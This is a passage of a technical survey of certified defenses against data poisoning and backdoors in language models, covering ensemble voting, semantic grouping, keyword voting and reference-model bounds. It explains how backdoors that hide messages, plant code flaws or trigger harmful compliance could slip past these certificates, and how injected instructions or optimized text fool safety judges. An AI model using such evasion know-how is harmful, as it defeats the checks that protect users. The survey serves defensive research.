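A model that samples its answers may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. Fixing the random numbers makes each vote deterministic, but the defender may care more about how often bad answers occur. Let p_i be the probability that model i's answer to the prompt has the bad property. The defender can take the median of the p_i over the shard models, and a few corrupted models can't move this median very far.

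Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, give the bound. Let n be odd, and let c be the number of models whose p_i is at most some limit ξ. If the median is at most ξ, it stays there as long as the attacker corrupts no more than

c − (n + 1)/2

models. The median is at most ξ when at least (n + 1)/2 of the values are, and each corrupted model can remove only one value from that group. In effect, every model votes on whether its own probability is within the limit.

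Take 21 models with these probabilities of giving a harmful answer:

| Probability of a harmful answer | Models |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11 |
| 4% | 6 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 60% | 2 |

The median is 1%. For a limit of 5%, c is 17, so the certificate covers 17 − 11 = 6 records. Six corrupted models can raise the median to at most 4%, but seven can raise it to 10%.

In practice, the defender has to estimate each p_i by sampling. If none of 100 answers from a model is harmful, the true probability of a harmful answer could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Even this rough estimate requires 2,100 answers per prompt for 21 models.

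If the system picks a model at random and releases a sample from it, the chance that the user gets a harmful answer is the average of the p_i, not the median. In this example, the average is 8.3%. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, r corrupted models can raise the average by at most r/n. This bound holds for every set of bad outputs, including ones that no classifier can recognize, but with six corrupted models out of 21 it allows an increase of 29 percentage points. A defender can use the median to decide whether to refuse, but lowering the risk of the released text requires a different sampling method, such as the one Kalai and colleagues propose.

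### Trusting the classifier

What a certificate means depends on how responses are labelled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance and counts the middle level, partial compliance, as harmful. That cutoff is a choice, and changing it can change the results. In *AI Security Literacy* (2026), raising the threshold of a toxicity score from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of texts labelled toxic from 35.6% to 12.4%. The choice of judge also matters. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), five judge models gave the same 330 responses average harmfulness scores between 3.17 and 3.58 out of 5. A certificate should therefore name the classifier, its version and its threshold.

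Classifiers also make mistakes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety classifiers on 100 responses, half of them harmful. The best classifier missed 2% of the harmful responses, and the worst missed 50%. Rewriting the responses as stories raised one classifier's miss rate from 12% to 36%, though human judgments stayed the same.

A vote would cancel out most such mistakes if they were independent, but the same classifier reads all 20 answers to the same prompt, so it may make the same mistake on every one. For example, a prompt that asks for a story could make every model write in the style that the classifier handles badly. The vote would then produce a wrong label, and the certificate would correctly prove that poisoning can't change it.

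Judges seem to do especially badly on the outputs of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared their verdicts with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so these cases were probably harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

An attacker can also write text to fool the classifier. In tests by Eiras and colleagues, the best classifier missed every harmful response after simple additions that left the harmful content in place. *ContiGuard* (2026) reports that deliberately altered text reduced the performance of existing toxicity detectors by 14.4% to 35.8%.

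With a fixed refusal, fooling the classifier this way gains the attacker nothing beyond the r votes of the corrupted models, because the proof already allows those models to vote arbitrarily. But if the system releases text that a shard model wrote, one deceptive answer may be enough for the attack to succeed.

However, the classifier has to read each answer separately. If a judge model reads all 20 answers in one prompt, an instruction hidden in one of them could change the labels of the other 19, and the certificate would no longer hold.

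The proof also assumes that the classifier stays the same when the training data changes. If the attacker can poison the classifier's own training data, a single record might change all 20 labels, which reduces the certified budget to zero. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoned data can survive filtering, so filtering the classifier's data isn't a complete solution. The defender could instead split that data into 20 parts, train a classifier on each, and pair each classifier with one shard model. A poisoned record in either dataset would then change at most one vote, but the classifiers would be weaker.

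### Certifying a total score

Researchers in reinforcement learning had already certified a summary of behavior instead of the behavior itself. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn from recorded games, with each whole game counted as one record. They trained up to 50 agents on separate parts of the data and had them vote on each move. One certificate proves that a particular move stays the same. Another gives a lower bound on the total reward, however the attacker changes the moves.

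To compute that bound, they first find every move that could win the vote under an attack with budget r. They then repeat this search in the situation each move leads to, building a tree of possible games. The certified bound is the lowest total reward of any game in the tree. They find the moves with the same vote count that Ghitu and Wicker later presented as new in Targeted Partition Aggregation, except for how it handles ties.

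The search requires a finite list of moves and an environment where the same move always has the same result. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed both restrictions by adding noise during training. They could guarantee at least half of the original reward with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA.

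But their guarantee is for the average reward, which can hardly change when a backdoor is rarely triggered. For example, a driving agent might crash only when it sees a sign that appears on one trip in 10,000. Wu and colleagues bound the reward of a particular run, so their certificate would cover a run where the sign appears.

Text generation fits COPA's requirements well because the list of tokens is finite and appending a token always has the same result. With lockstep decoding, where the models vote on each token, a defender could build the tree of all texts that r poisoned records can cause and have the classifier check each one. If they all pass, the guarantee covers the text that the user receives. Xiang and colleagues used a similar tree but needed a reference answer to score the texts, whereas a yes-or-no classifier could work for a live user.

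However, a few close votes can make this tree very large, and the classifier must label every text in it correctly, including the one that best suits the attacker.

### Predicates for the five backdoors

For backdoor A, the predicate can be "is readable". A trusted language model can measure how predictable each answer is, and the system can release one that is predictable enough. An ensemble can give a readable answer if at least one shard model writes one, whereas a filter on a single poisoned model would leave the user with no answer.

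Backdoor B is the best match for this method. If all 20 models refuse a harmful request with the trigger and ties count as refusals, ten poisoned records cannot change the system's fixed refusal. The proof covers the whole response, so the system can't start with an apology and then comply. The clean models still have to refuse, and the classifier has to recognize their refusals.

For backdoor C, the predicate can be "contains no flaw that this analyzer detects", which covers known kinds of flaws but not disguised ones. Kalai and colleagues point out that some planted flaws are provably hard to find by inspecting the code, so better analyzers can't catch every disguised flaw.

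For backdoor D, it is easy to check whether a text mentions Tesla, and a vote can certify whether the clean ensemble would give the same yes-or-no answer. But the defender doesn't know which company the attacker chose, and checking many companies at once can fail even without an attack. Suppose three models recommend an electric car, and one names Tesla, one BYD and one Volkswagen. Two of the three models don't mention any given company, so by majority vote the released text should mention none of them, but every model's answer mentions one.

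Backdoor E has no usable predicate when the hidden message is provably undetectable. A fixed refusal can carry at most one bit of the secret, which the attacker might send through whether the system refuses, while any answer a shard model writes could contain much more.

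## Voting over groups of answers that mean the same

Most questions have more than two possible answers. "Water boils at 100 °C" and "Water boils at 90 °C" are both readable and polite, and neither is a refusal, so none of those predicates separates them. To tell them apart while ignoring differences in wording, we need a separate label for each meaning.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found a way to produce such labels automatically. They wanted to measure how unsure a single model is, so they sampled several answers to the same question and checked how many different meanings came up. In their method, two answers mean the same if each entails the other, that is, if a reader could infer either one from the other. An entailment model, a small language model trained to compare two statements, makes this judgment. It sees the question too, so "Paris" can match "The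 capital of France is Paris." The grouping works like this:

1. The first answer starts a group and becomes its representative.
2. The entailment model compares the next answer with the representative of each existing group, in both directions.
3. If the answer and a representative entail each other, the answer joins that group. If no representative matches, it starts a new group.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every answer has a group.

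Kuhn and colleagues compute semantic entropy from the groups as −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the probability of group c. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when every text counts separately, but 0.33 when the two Paris answers count as one. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also gives a simpler version in which p_c is the share of sampled answers in group c.

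An ensemble can vote over the same groups and release an answer from the largest one. In the boiling-water example, the four wordings that split the vote 6–5–5–4 become one group with 20 votes. The usual formula for the certified budget doesn't apply here, although it would raise the budget from zero to nine records.

### Why one poisoned answer can change many votes

The majority-vote certificate requires each vote to depend on a single shard. Yes-or-no labels meet this requirement, but cluster labels don't, because each one depends on all 20 answers. One poisoned record still changes only one answer, but that answer can change how the other 19 are grouped.

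Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that an entailment model's judgments of equivalence are not always transitive. Because the model sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, it can label A and B as equivalent, and B and C as equivalent, but not A and C. The groups can therefore depend on the order of the answers. This caused no noticeable problem in their samples, but an attacker can look for such cases.

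Suppose 10 models answer 100 °C, 5 answer 90 °C and 5 answer 95 °C. The lead is 5, which would normally certify the winning answer against two poisoned records. The attacker corrupts model 1, whose answer comes first, and makes it write "Somewhere around 90 to 95 °C" instead of "100 °C". If the entailment model matches this answer with both false ones, all 10 false answers join its group, which then wins 11–9.

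Changing a representative can also split a group. Suppose model 1 answers "100 °C, which is 212 °F or 373 K". Of the other models, 5 give only the Celsius figure, 5 only the Fahrenheit figure and 4 only the kelvin figure. The entailment model matches each of these answers with model 1's but doesn't match the three different figures with one another. The remaining 5 models answer 90 °C, so the vote is 15–5 and would seem to certify four records. If the attacker makes model 1 answer 90 °C, the correct group splits into three and the false answer wins with 6 votes against 5, 5 and 4.

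In the worst case, the corrupted model 1 writes a text that contains a harmful instruction but that the entailment model still matches with every correct answer. All 20 answers then end up in one group. If the system releases the group's representative, the user gets the attacker's text with an apparent budget of nine.

| Attack with one poisoned record | Groups before | Budget from the usual formula | Groups after | True budget |
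|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two groups | 10–5–5 | 2 | 11–9, false answer wins | 0 |
| Split a group | 15–5 | 4 | 6–5–5–4, false answer wins | 0 |
| Capture a group | 20–0 | 9 | 20–0, attacker's text represents the group | 0 |

Comparing each answer with the whole group instead of one representative doesn't solve the problem. If the system groups all answers linked by a chain of matches, the order no longer matters, but a single answer from any model can then merge two groups by matching an answer in each.

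Statisticians know this problem from numerical data. *Some issues in robust clustering* (2023) describes how a single distant point can force the original clusters to merge when the number of clusters is fixed. According to *Consistency, breakdown robustness, and algorithms for robust improper maximum likelihood clustering* (2013), useful guarantees in this situation require strongly separated clusters. For text, the defender would have to prove that nothing an attacker could write will match two groups, which nobody can prove about a neural entailment model.

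*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) treats the comparisons as noisy. It assumes that equivalent answers match with one probability and different answers with another, and uses spectral clustering to recover the groups from the overall pattern of matches. This can average out random mistakes, but may not remove mistakes an attacker causes, because those aren't random.

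### Can an attacker fool the comparison?

Comparisons of meaning often fail even without an attack. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested the common methods on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. One method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and compares the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average similarity between a correct answer and a copy with only the key fact changed was 0.91. Entailment models had the opposite problem. When two correct answers had very different lengths, their average score was only 0.29. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), three grouping methods agreed with a human rater on 79% to 89% of pairs.

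An entailment model's accuracy also depends on the quality of the text. Kuhn and colleagues found that theirs was correct on 92.7% of hand-labelled cases from one dataset and about 95% from another, but on only 61% when a high sampling temperature produced many nonsensical answers.

Shen and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for errors by the entailment model. Their system answers the question once from each retrieved document, uses the entailment model to mark pairs of answers that contradict each other, and keeps the largest set of documents with no marked pairs among their answers. They prove that this set is very likely to contain no malicious documents if there are enough documents, at most a fifth of them are malicious, and the entailment model's error rates are low.

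The required error rates are demanding. With eight honest documents and two malicious ones, the model must report a false contradiction between honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. It must also miss fewer than about 32% of the contradictions between honest and malicious answers, and fewer still if it reports many false contradictions. The model they use is wrong on about 9% of an ordinary test set and 30% of a deliberately difficult one. Those figures include other kinds of error, so they don't prove that the model fails the condition, but they suggest it has little margin for error. An average error rate is also a poor guide to how the model performs against an attacker who can try many texts and use one that it gets wrong.

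Some systems use a general-purpose language model as the judge. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and put both answers in its prompt. A poisoned answer could therefore include an instruction to reply "entailment", and that instruction would be in the prompt for each comparison with the other 19 answers.

Attacks on judges that score responses suggest this is a practical concern. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes RobustJudge, which tested 15 attacks and 7 defenses on 12 judge models and found the judges broadly vulnerable. Changing the prompt template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Alibaba's commercial judge resisted the usual attacks, but optimized text followed by a long irrelevant ending raised its average scores from about 1.5 to over 6.0. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites another RobustJudge result, in which optimized attacks got judges to classify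 100% of harmful outputs as safe. These attacks changed scores rather than judgments of equivalence, but getting a judge to treat two answers as equivalent is a similar task.

### Labelling each answer by itself

The certificate works again if the system fixes the possible meanings before it reads any answer. For example, a short program could extract the temperature from each answer, convert it to Celsius, round it and use the result as the label. "100 °C", "212 °F" and "373 K" then count as the same vote, and a 15–5 result certifies that poisoning four records cannot change the winning meaning. This works well for numbers, dates, names and multiple-choice questions, but somebody has to know in advance what kind of answer to expect.

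For other questions, a model that never saw the untrusted records could write several candidate answers as fixed centers. The entailment model compares each shard model's answer with these centers and assigns it to the one it matches, or to "none of these". A poisoned answer can make the entailment model mislabel only that answer, so it changes one vote. With five centers, 20 answers need 100 comparisons, while comparing every pair of answers would take 190.

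The system can also release the text of the winning center. As with a fixed refusal, the certificate for the vote then covers the whole response. But the ensemble can only choose among answers that the other model could write. If that model can't give the correct boiling point of water, all 20 correct votes may go to "none of these".

### Voting on keywords

The keyword version of RobustRAG doesn't need a list of meanings. A language model writes the final answer from keywords that enough of the separate answers share. Xiang and colleagues count each keyword at most once per answer, so r corrupted answers can add at most r to a keyword's count, however often they repeat it.

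In their setting the attacker adds malicious passages. In a partition ensemble, a corrupted model replaces an honest answer, so it can also lower a count by one. If c is a keyword's count and μ the threshold, then

- the keyword always survives if c − r ≥ μ,
- it never survives if c + r < μ,
- otherwise the attacker may be able to decide.

With 20 answers, a threshold of 10 and r = 3, the counts might be:

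| Keyword | Count | Possible counts under attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 16 | 13 to 19 | Always survives |
| sea level | 11 | 8 to 14 | Attacker may decide |
| pressure | 8 | 5 to 11 | Attacker may decide |
| 90 °C | 3 | 0 to 6 | Never survives |

Two undecided keywords allow four keyword sets. If the writing model is deterministic, there are at most four possible responses, and the defender can generate and check them all. The proof thus gives a complete list of the responses the attacker can cause, but it does not guarantee that the response stays the same. Fifteen undecided keywords allow 32,768 sets, and Xiang and colleagues count the certificate as failed when there are more than fifteen.

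In their experiments, free-text answers were much harder to certify than answers chosen from a fixed list. With one malicious passage among ten, keyword voting certified correct answers to 38% of open questions from the RealtimeQA dataset for Mistral-7B and 34% for Llama2-7B. On the multiple-choice version, where an ordinary majority vote was possible, the figures were 71% and 69%. Without an attack, Mistral-7B answered 71% of the open questions correctly with keyword voting, so the certificate covered about half of its correct answers.

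Keywords also lose the relations between words, so the method works best for short factual answers. For example, "Take 5 mg, not 50 mg" and "Take 50 mg, not 5 mg" could produce the same keywords, leaving the writing model with no information about which dose was right.

### Certifying that the answer stays close

Another option is a guarantee that lets the answer change but limits how much. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) proves such a guarantee for small changes to a model's input. The method runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs.

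The argument also applies to a partition ensemble. Let d be a distance between answers, and let z be the center of the smallest ball that contains a majority (at least 11) of the 20 answers.

1. Choose R so that the ball of radius R around z contains at least 11 + r answers. After r answers change, it still contains at least 11.
2. The poisoned ensemble returns z′, the center of its own smallest majority ball. The radius of that ball is at most R, because the ball around z also qualifies.
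3. Two groups of 11 out of 20 answers must overlap, so some answer y lies in both balls. Therefore d(z, z′) ≤ d(z, y) + d(y, z′) ≤ 2R.

The center of a ball usually isn't a readable text, so in practice the system returns the answer that is closest to a majority of the others. The limit then becomes 3R. If the distance is the number of words that differ, and 14 of the 20 answers are within two words of the released one, three poisoned records can change it by at most six words. Even a one-word change can reverse an answer's meaning, for example by replacing "never" with "always".

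Step 3 uses the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. So if a bridging answer y is close to both z and z′, then z and z′ can't be far from each other. Entailment judgments don't have to follow such a rule, which is why a bridging answer could merge two groups earlier.

*PRA-RAG*, by Tan and colleagues, applies the idea to retrieved passages. With eight passages, it forms all 56 combinations of three, turns each into a vector, and finds the combination whose vector is closest to a majority of the others. It then averages the embeddings of those three passages, giving more weight to passages similar to the question, and passes the result to the language model. The guarantee covers only one poisoned passage, because one affects 21 of the 56 combinations, while two affect 36, which is more than half.

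The defense worked well in experiments. On questions from Google searches, with one of eight passages poisoned, it reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral-7B from 46% to 1%. The certificate is much weaker, because it limits only the angle by which the embedding of the retrieved text can move and doesn't cover the answer that the language model then writes. Under attack, the average certified limits ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or 48 to 134 degrees. The contradictory answers that Hoche and colleagues tested were only about 24 degrees apart on average (a similarity of 0.91). This comparison is rough because the two papers embed different texts with different models, but a limit of 48 degrees probably allows a completely different fact.

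The theorem also doesn't cover some of the reported limits, because it requires most combinations to be clean. In one test with 20 passages, 4 of them poisoned, only 28% of the combinations of five were clean, yet the paper reports a limit of 0.83. The main text says that clean and poisoned passages don't need to be clearly separated for the method to work, but an appendix assumes that they are in order to show that the method selects clean passages.

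Distance works best when the answer is a number. Suppose 21 models recommend these doses of a drug:

| Dose | Models |
|---|---|
| 4 mg | 5 |
| 5 mg | 6 |
| 6 mg | 6 |
| 50 mg | 4 |

A vote ends in a tie and certifies nothing. Four extreme values raise the average to 13.6 mg, while the median is 5 mg. The method of Hammoudeh and Lowd can certify a range for the median by finding how many poisoned records each end can withstand and taking the smaller number. Seventeen models recommend at most 6 mg, and 11 are enough to keep the median there, so the upper end withstands 17 − 11 = 6 records. All 21 recommend at least 4 mg, so the lower end withstands 10. Six poisoned records therefore can't move the released dose outside 4 to 6 mg. If the system puts the median into a fixed sentence, this guarantee also covers the text the patient reads.

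The geometric median is a similar tool for embeddings. According to *Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees* (2023), an attacker must change at least half of a cluster's points to move the median arbitrarily far. But the median is a point in embedding space, not a sentence, and a small shift can still change the fact that matters in the answer.

### Harm inside a group

Suppose the grouping itself is perfectly secure. If g(y) is the group of text y, the certificate proves

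g(F_D′(x)) = g(F_D(x)) for every D′ with |D △ D′| ≤ r

A guarantee that poisoning won't change the winning group rules out the bad outputs U only if none of them is in the same group as the clean answer. An attacker who can find a bad text in that group can plant a backdoor without changing the result of the vote.

Such texts can be very close to the correct one. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer ends in "G12C" and a common wrong one in "G12D", so a comparison that mostly measures overlap in wording could easily group them. But stricter comparisons split answers that should count as the same. In another of their examples, the entailment method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", although the exact day probably didn't matter. Smaller groups reduce the number of wrong answers a backdoor could produce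 that would still be grouped with the correct one, but they also split more votes. If each group contains only one text, the method is the same as exact matching.

Better comparison models only partly solve this. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to focus on whichever fact answers the question. Its average score for detecting wrong answers was 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier method and 0.5 for guessing. But such an encoder learns to ignore everything else in the response. If a poisoned model answers "Paris" and adds a link to the attacker's website, a comparison based only on the capital will correctly group it with the other answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distances between their embeddings instead of using an entailment model, but a group can still contain a harmful variant.

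Long answers make the problem worse because they contain many facts. Farquhar and colleagues had to break biographies into separate claims before they could compare meanings. A defender could vote on each claim, but would then need a trusted model to combine the winning claims into a text, as in keyword voting.

Results for the five test backdoors depend heavily on who writes the released text. Backdoor A's gibberish rarely matches any other output, so it gets few votes when answers are grouped by meaning. If 12 of 20 models each write different gibberish and the other 8 agree on an answer, that answer wins with 8 votes against 1 for each piece of gibberish. The certificate doesn't guarantee this outcome, because the attacker could have made all 12 models write the same thing.

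Refusals of the same request mean roughly the same thing, while harmful answers to it can differ in content. Against backdoor B, a vote over meanings therefore tends to favor refusing, unless the attacker trains the models to give one particular harmful answer. To get a guarantee, the defender still needs "refusal" as a fixed label, which makes the certificate much the same as with a yes-or-no vote.

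Backdoor C can survive this kind of voting because unsafe code can end up in the same group as safe code. The safe and unsafe versions of the Flask code produce the same page for an ordinary visitor, so a judge that checks whether two programs do the same thing may well group them together. Labeling each program by its own results on a fixed set of tests keeps one vote per model, but the two versions get different labels only if some test happens to exploit the flaw.

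Backdoor E hides its message in the choice of words, and grouping by meaning is designed to ignore word choice. Releasing a shard model's text could therefore leak the whole secret. Releasing a fixed center instead prevents this as long as the poisoning stays within the certified budget. If there are only eight possible responses, even an attacker who controls every shard model can send at most three bits per response.

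Keyword voting is the most useful of these methods against backdoor D. If 2 of 20 clean answers mention Tesla and the threshold is 10, an attacker needs eight poisoned records to get the name to the writing model, so keyword voting guarantees that up to seven cannot do so. On a question about electric cars, however, nine clean answers might mention Tesla, and then one poisoned record could be enough.

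## Bounding the output by a trusted or separately trained reference model

Matching texts or meanings is not the only way to limit what poisoned data can do. A defender can compare probabilities instead. This requires a reference model q, which has never trained on the suspect data. The released system p must then never make any set of outputs much more likely than q does:

p(U | x) ≤ 2^b · q(U | x) for every set U of outputs

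The allowance b is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the limit. At b = 0 the two models must be identical.

The bound can be proved one text at a time. Let b be the largest value of log₂ [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] over all texts y that p can produce. Then p(y | x) ≤ 2^b · q(y | x) for each text, and summing over the texts in U gives the bound. This works for any set U, even if nobody can list its texts, so U can include every paraphrase of a harmful answer and every text that hides a secret.

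Suppose the reference produces a bad output once in a billion tries. An allowance of 10 bits raises the limit to about one in a million, and 20 bits to about one in a thousand. At 30 bits the limit is above 1, so it rules out nothing.

### Two models trained on separate halves

Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed this kind of bound in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. Their condition, near access-freeness, requires a model's output distribution to stay within a given number of bits of that of a "safe" model trained without the copyrighted work.

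Training a separate safe model for every work would cost too much, so they split the data into two halves and train one model on each, q₁ and q₂. If a work appears in only one half, the other model is safe for that work. A rule called CP-Δ (CP stands for copy protection) then gives every text the smaller of the two probabilities and rescales the result:

p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

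Here Z(x) is the sum of these minimums over all texts. It is the overlap of the two models, meaning the probability mass that they jointly place on the same outputs, and it equals 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance used earlier for coordinated sampling. Since the minimum is never larger than either probability, p(y | x) is at most q₁(y | x)/Z(x) and at most q₂(y | x)/Z(x). The allowance is therefore

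b = log₂(1/Z(x)) = −log₂(1 − TV)

In one example, each model recites a work from its own half of the data 50% of the time and otherwise writes text that both could produce. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is zero for both works, so the combined model never recites either.

The same rule can limit poisoning. If all the poisoned records are in one half, the model trained on the other half is a clean reference, and the defender doesn't need to know which model that is. But two poisoned records could land in different halves, and then neither model would be clean. Vyas and colleagues handle works that appear in m records by training m + 1 models, so that at least one cannot have seen the work. By the same argument, a poisoning budget of r requires r + 1 models, which leads to rules for aggregating many models.

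But the bound loosens as the two models diverge, and a trigger makes them diverge if only one half contains the poison. Suppose that on a triggered prompt the clean model gives the bad text a probability of one in a billion. The poisoned model produces the bad text with the probability in the first column and otherwise behaves like the clean one.

| Poisoned model's probability of the bad text | Overlap Z | Allowance b (bits) | Combined model's probability of the bad text |
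|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 in a billion |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.6 | 1 in 10 million |
| 99.9999% | 1 in a million | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9999999% | 2 in a billion | 29 | 1 in 2 |

So the rule nearly eliminates a backdoor that works 99% of the time, but not one that almost never fails. In the last row, each model assigns little probability to anything the other would write, and the rescaling magnifies whatever probability is left.

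### When the bound varies with the prompt

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) gives an extreme example of this, a model that satisfies the theorem and still reproduces its training data word for word. The construction starts from a training algorithm that stores every work under a short description of its ideas. When a prompt matches a stored description, the model returns the work. Otherwise it answers like an ordinary language model.

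When CP-Δ splits the data, one half contains the work, so on the matching prompt the model trained on that half gives the work a probability of 1 and every other text 0. The other model gives the work a tiny positive probability. The minimum of the two is therefore zero for every text except the work, and rescaling raises the work's probability to 1. In Cohen's example, a one-sentence description of the themes of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* gets the model to output the book. The theorem still holds, because the two models barely overlap on this prompt, which makes the allowance very large.

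The description works like a trigger. A bound that varies with the prompt therefore protects against poisoning on triggered prompts only if someone computes it for those prompts and acts on the result. An average over ordinary prompts won't show how large the bound is on triggered ones. Vyas and colleagues measured an average allowance of 0.228 bits per token for two 350-million-parameter models on their training text, but a poisoned pair could have a similar average.

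Computing the bound is also hard. In *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) note that an exact calculation for whole texts must cover an astronomical number of possible outputs. They add that when the safe models disagree, it may be impossible to meet a strict limit chosen in advance. A defender could still apply CP-Δ one token at a time, where the overlap is just a sum over the vocabulary. The allowances used at each token add up, so the system could keep a running total. If it abstained once the total passed a fixed limit, a reliable backdoor would cause abstentions instead of bad text.

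Even if a fixed limit holds for every prompt, it doesn't hold for many prompts combined. Cohen shows this with a model that should output coin flips but biases each flip slightly toward a bit of the training data. A limit of 0.1 bits allows the correct bit to come up 53.6% of the time, so a user who repeats each prompt often enough and takes the majority answer can recover the entire dataset. An attacker can combine information from many answers in this way, but the risk of at least one harmful answer grows more slowly. Over ten prompts, that risk is at most ten times the limit for one.

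### A guide that never reads the prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use a reference model to keep a chatbot on its topic. Their method, VALID, combines a large general model L with a small guide model G trained only on text from the intended topic. For a prompt x it works as follows:

1. L samples an answer y, which has N tokens.
2. The system computes log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)], where L(y | x) is the large model's probability of the answer and G(y) is the guide's probability of the same text without the prompt.
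3. If the result is at most bN, the system releases y. Here b is an allowance per token.
4. Otherwise L tries again. After T failed attempts, the system abstains.

Write M for the combined system. For every answer y and every prompt x,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(bN) · T · G(y)

The proof starts with a single attempt, in which L produces y with probability L(y | x). The system releases y only if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(bN) · G(y), so the chance that the attempt produces and releases y is at most 2^(bN) · G(y). There are at most T attempts, so the chance that any of them releases y is at most T · 2^(bN) · G(y).

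For example, suppose the guide assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to each token of a 20-token off-topic answer, so that G(y) = 10⁻⁶⁰. With b = 5 and T = 1, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ · 10⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If a jailbreak makes the large model almost certain to write this answer, the answer is certain to be rejected. Emde and colleagues explain that to get it released, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes the large model less likely to write it.

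They tested the method in three domains:

| Domain | Large model | Guide's parameters | Guide's main training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 34 million | TinyShakespeare |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million | Articles from 20 Newsgroups |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | PubMedQA |

In each domain, they set b so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. The bound was then below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic test texts in all three domains. In the medical domain, the bound for the median off-topic text was about 24 orders of magnitude below the large model's probability of writing that text after an ordinary prompt.

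With tighter bounds, the system releases fewer correct answers. The large medical model scored 73.4% on the PubMedQA benchmark. When Emde and colleagues counted only correct answers that the system would also release, the score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic test text and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

### Why the large model's poisoning budget doesn't matter

Emde and colleagues were mainly concerned with hostile prompts, but nothing in the proof depends on how L was trained. If the guide's training data is trustworthy, then

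M_D′(y | x) ≤ 2^(bN) · T · G(y) for every D′ and every x

where D′ is the large model's training set. There is no condition on |D △ D′|. The attacker may have written every record in D′, and x may contain any trigger. The bound also survives model poisoning, provided the defender computes L(y | x) correctly and samples from those same probabilities. No partition ensemble can offer this, since enough poisoned records will always win the vote.

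The attacker can still make the system abstain, by having the large model write something that the guide rejects every time.

The guarantee also depends entirely on the guide being trustworthy, and a guide trained for another purpose may not be. For the medical domain, Emde and colleagues fine-tuned the guide on answers from the large model. This is harmless when the goal is to keep a chatbot on topic, but if the large model were poisoned, its answers could poison the guide too. A defender would need to skip this step or take the answers from a trusted source.

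Vyas and colleagues suggest two other sources for a safe model: a small "golden dataset" that people have checked carefully, or data from before the copyrighted work existed. The golden dataset applies better to poisoning, because the defender usually doesn't know when an attack began.

### Single strings, paraphrases and length

The bound for VALID applies to one string at a time. To cover a set of bad answers, the defender has to add up the bounds for all of them. Suppose each string has a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, and a bad answer has three possible choices for each of ten words. The bounds for all its versions add up to about six in a million. With twenty such words, there are 3.5 billion versions and the total is 35%.

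Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute this sum, so they report the largest bound among the off-topic texts in a test set. In their example, a company that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year needs a limit of about 10⁻⁹. That calculation works for one particular string, but to cover the whole set of off-topic answers, the company would need a limit on the sum.

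For bad answers that all have N tokens, the sum is

M(U | x) ≤ 2^(bN) · T · G(U)

In the medical test, b = 5.35 best separated on-topic from off-topic answers. For a 100-token answer, the factor 2^(bN) is then about 10¹⁶¹. The guide may well give a single off-topic text a probability below 10⁻¹⁶¹, but the combined probability of all bad 100-token answers is much less likely to be that low.

A fixed allowance for the whole answer would solve this problem, since the factor would no longer grow with length, but it would also reject most long answers, including good ones. If the large model gives each token of a good answer twice the guide's probability, the log-ratio grows by one bit per token, and a total allowance of 20 bits runs out after 20 tokens. Emde and colleagues therefore divide the log-ratio by length.

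The bound for a single string is T · (2^b · g)^N, where g is the geometric mean of the probabilities the guide assigns to the string's tokens. This bound shrinks with length only if g is below 2^(−b), which is about 1/41 at b = 5.35.

The guide also can't detect whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. The guide would probably accept the same answer to a question about how often to shower. They also expect a small guide to fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical guide could therefore accept "Take 50 mg" when the right answer is "Take 5 mg".

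### References that read the prompt

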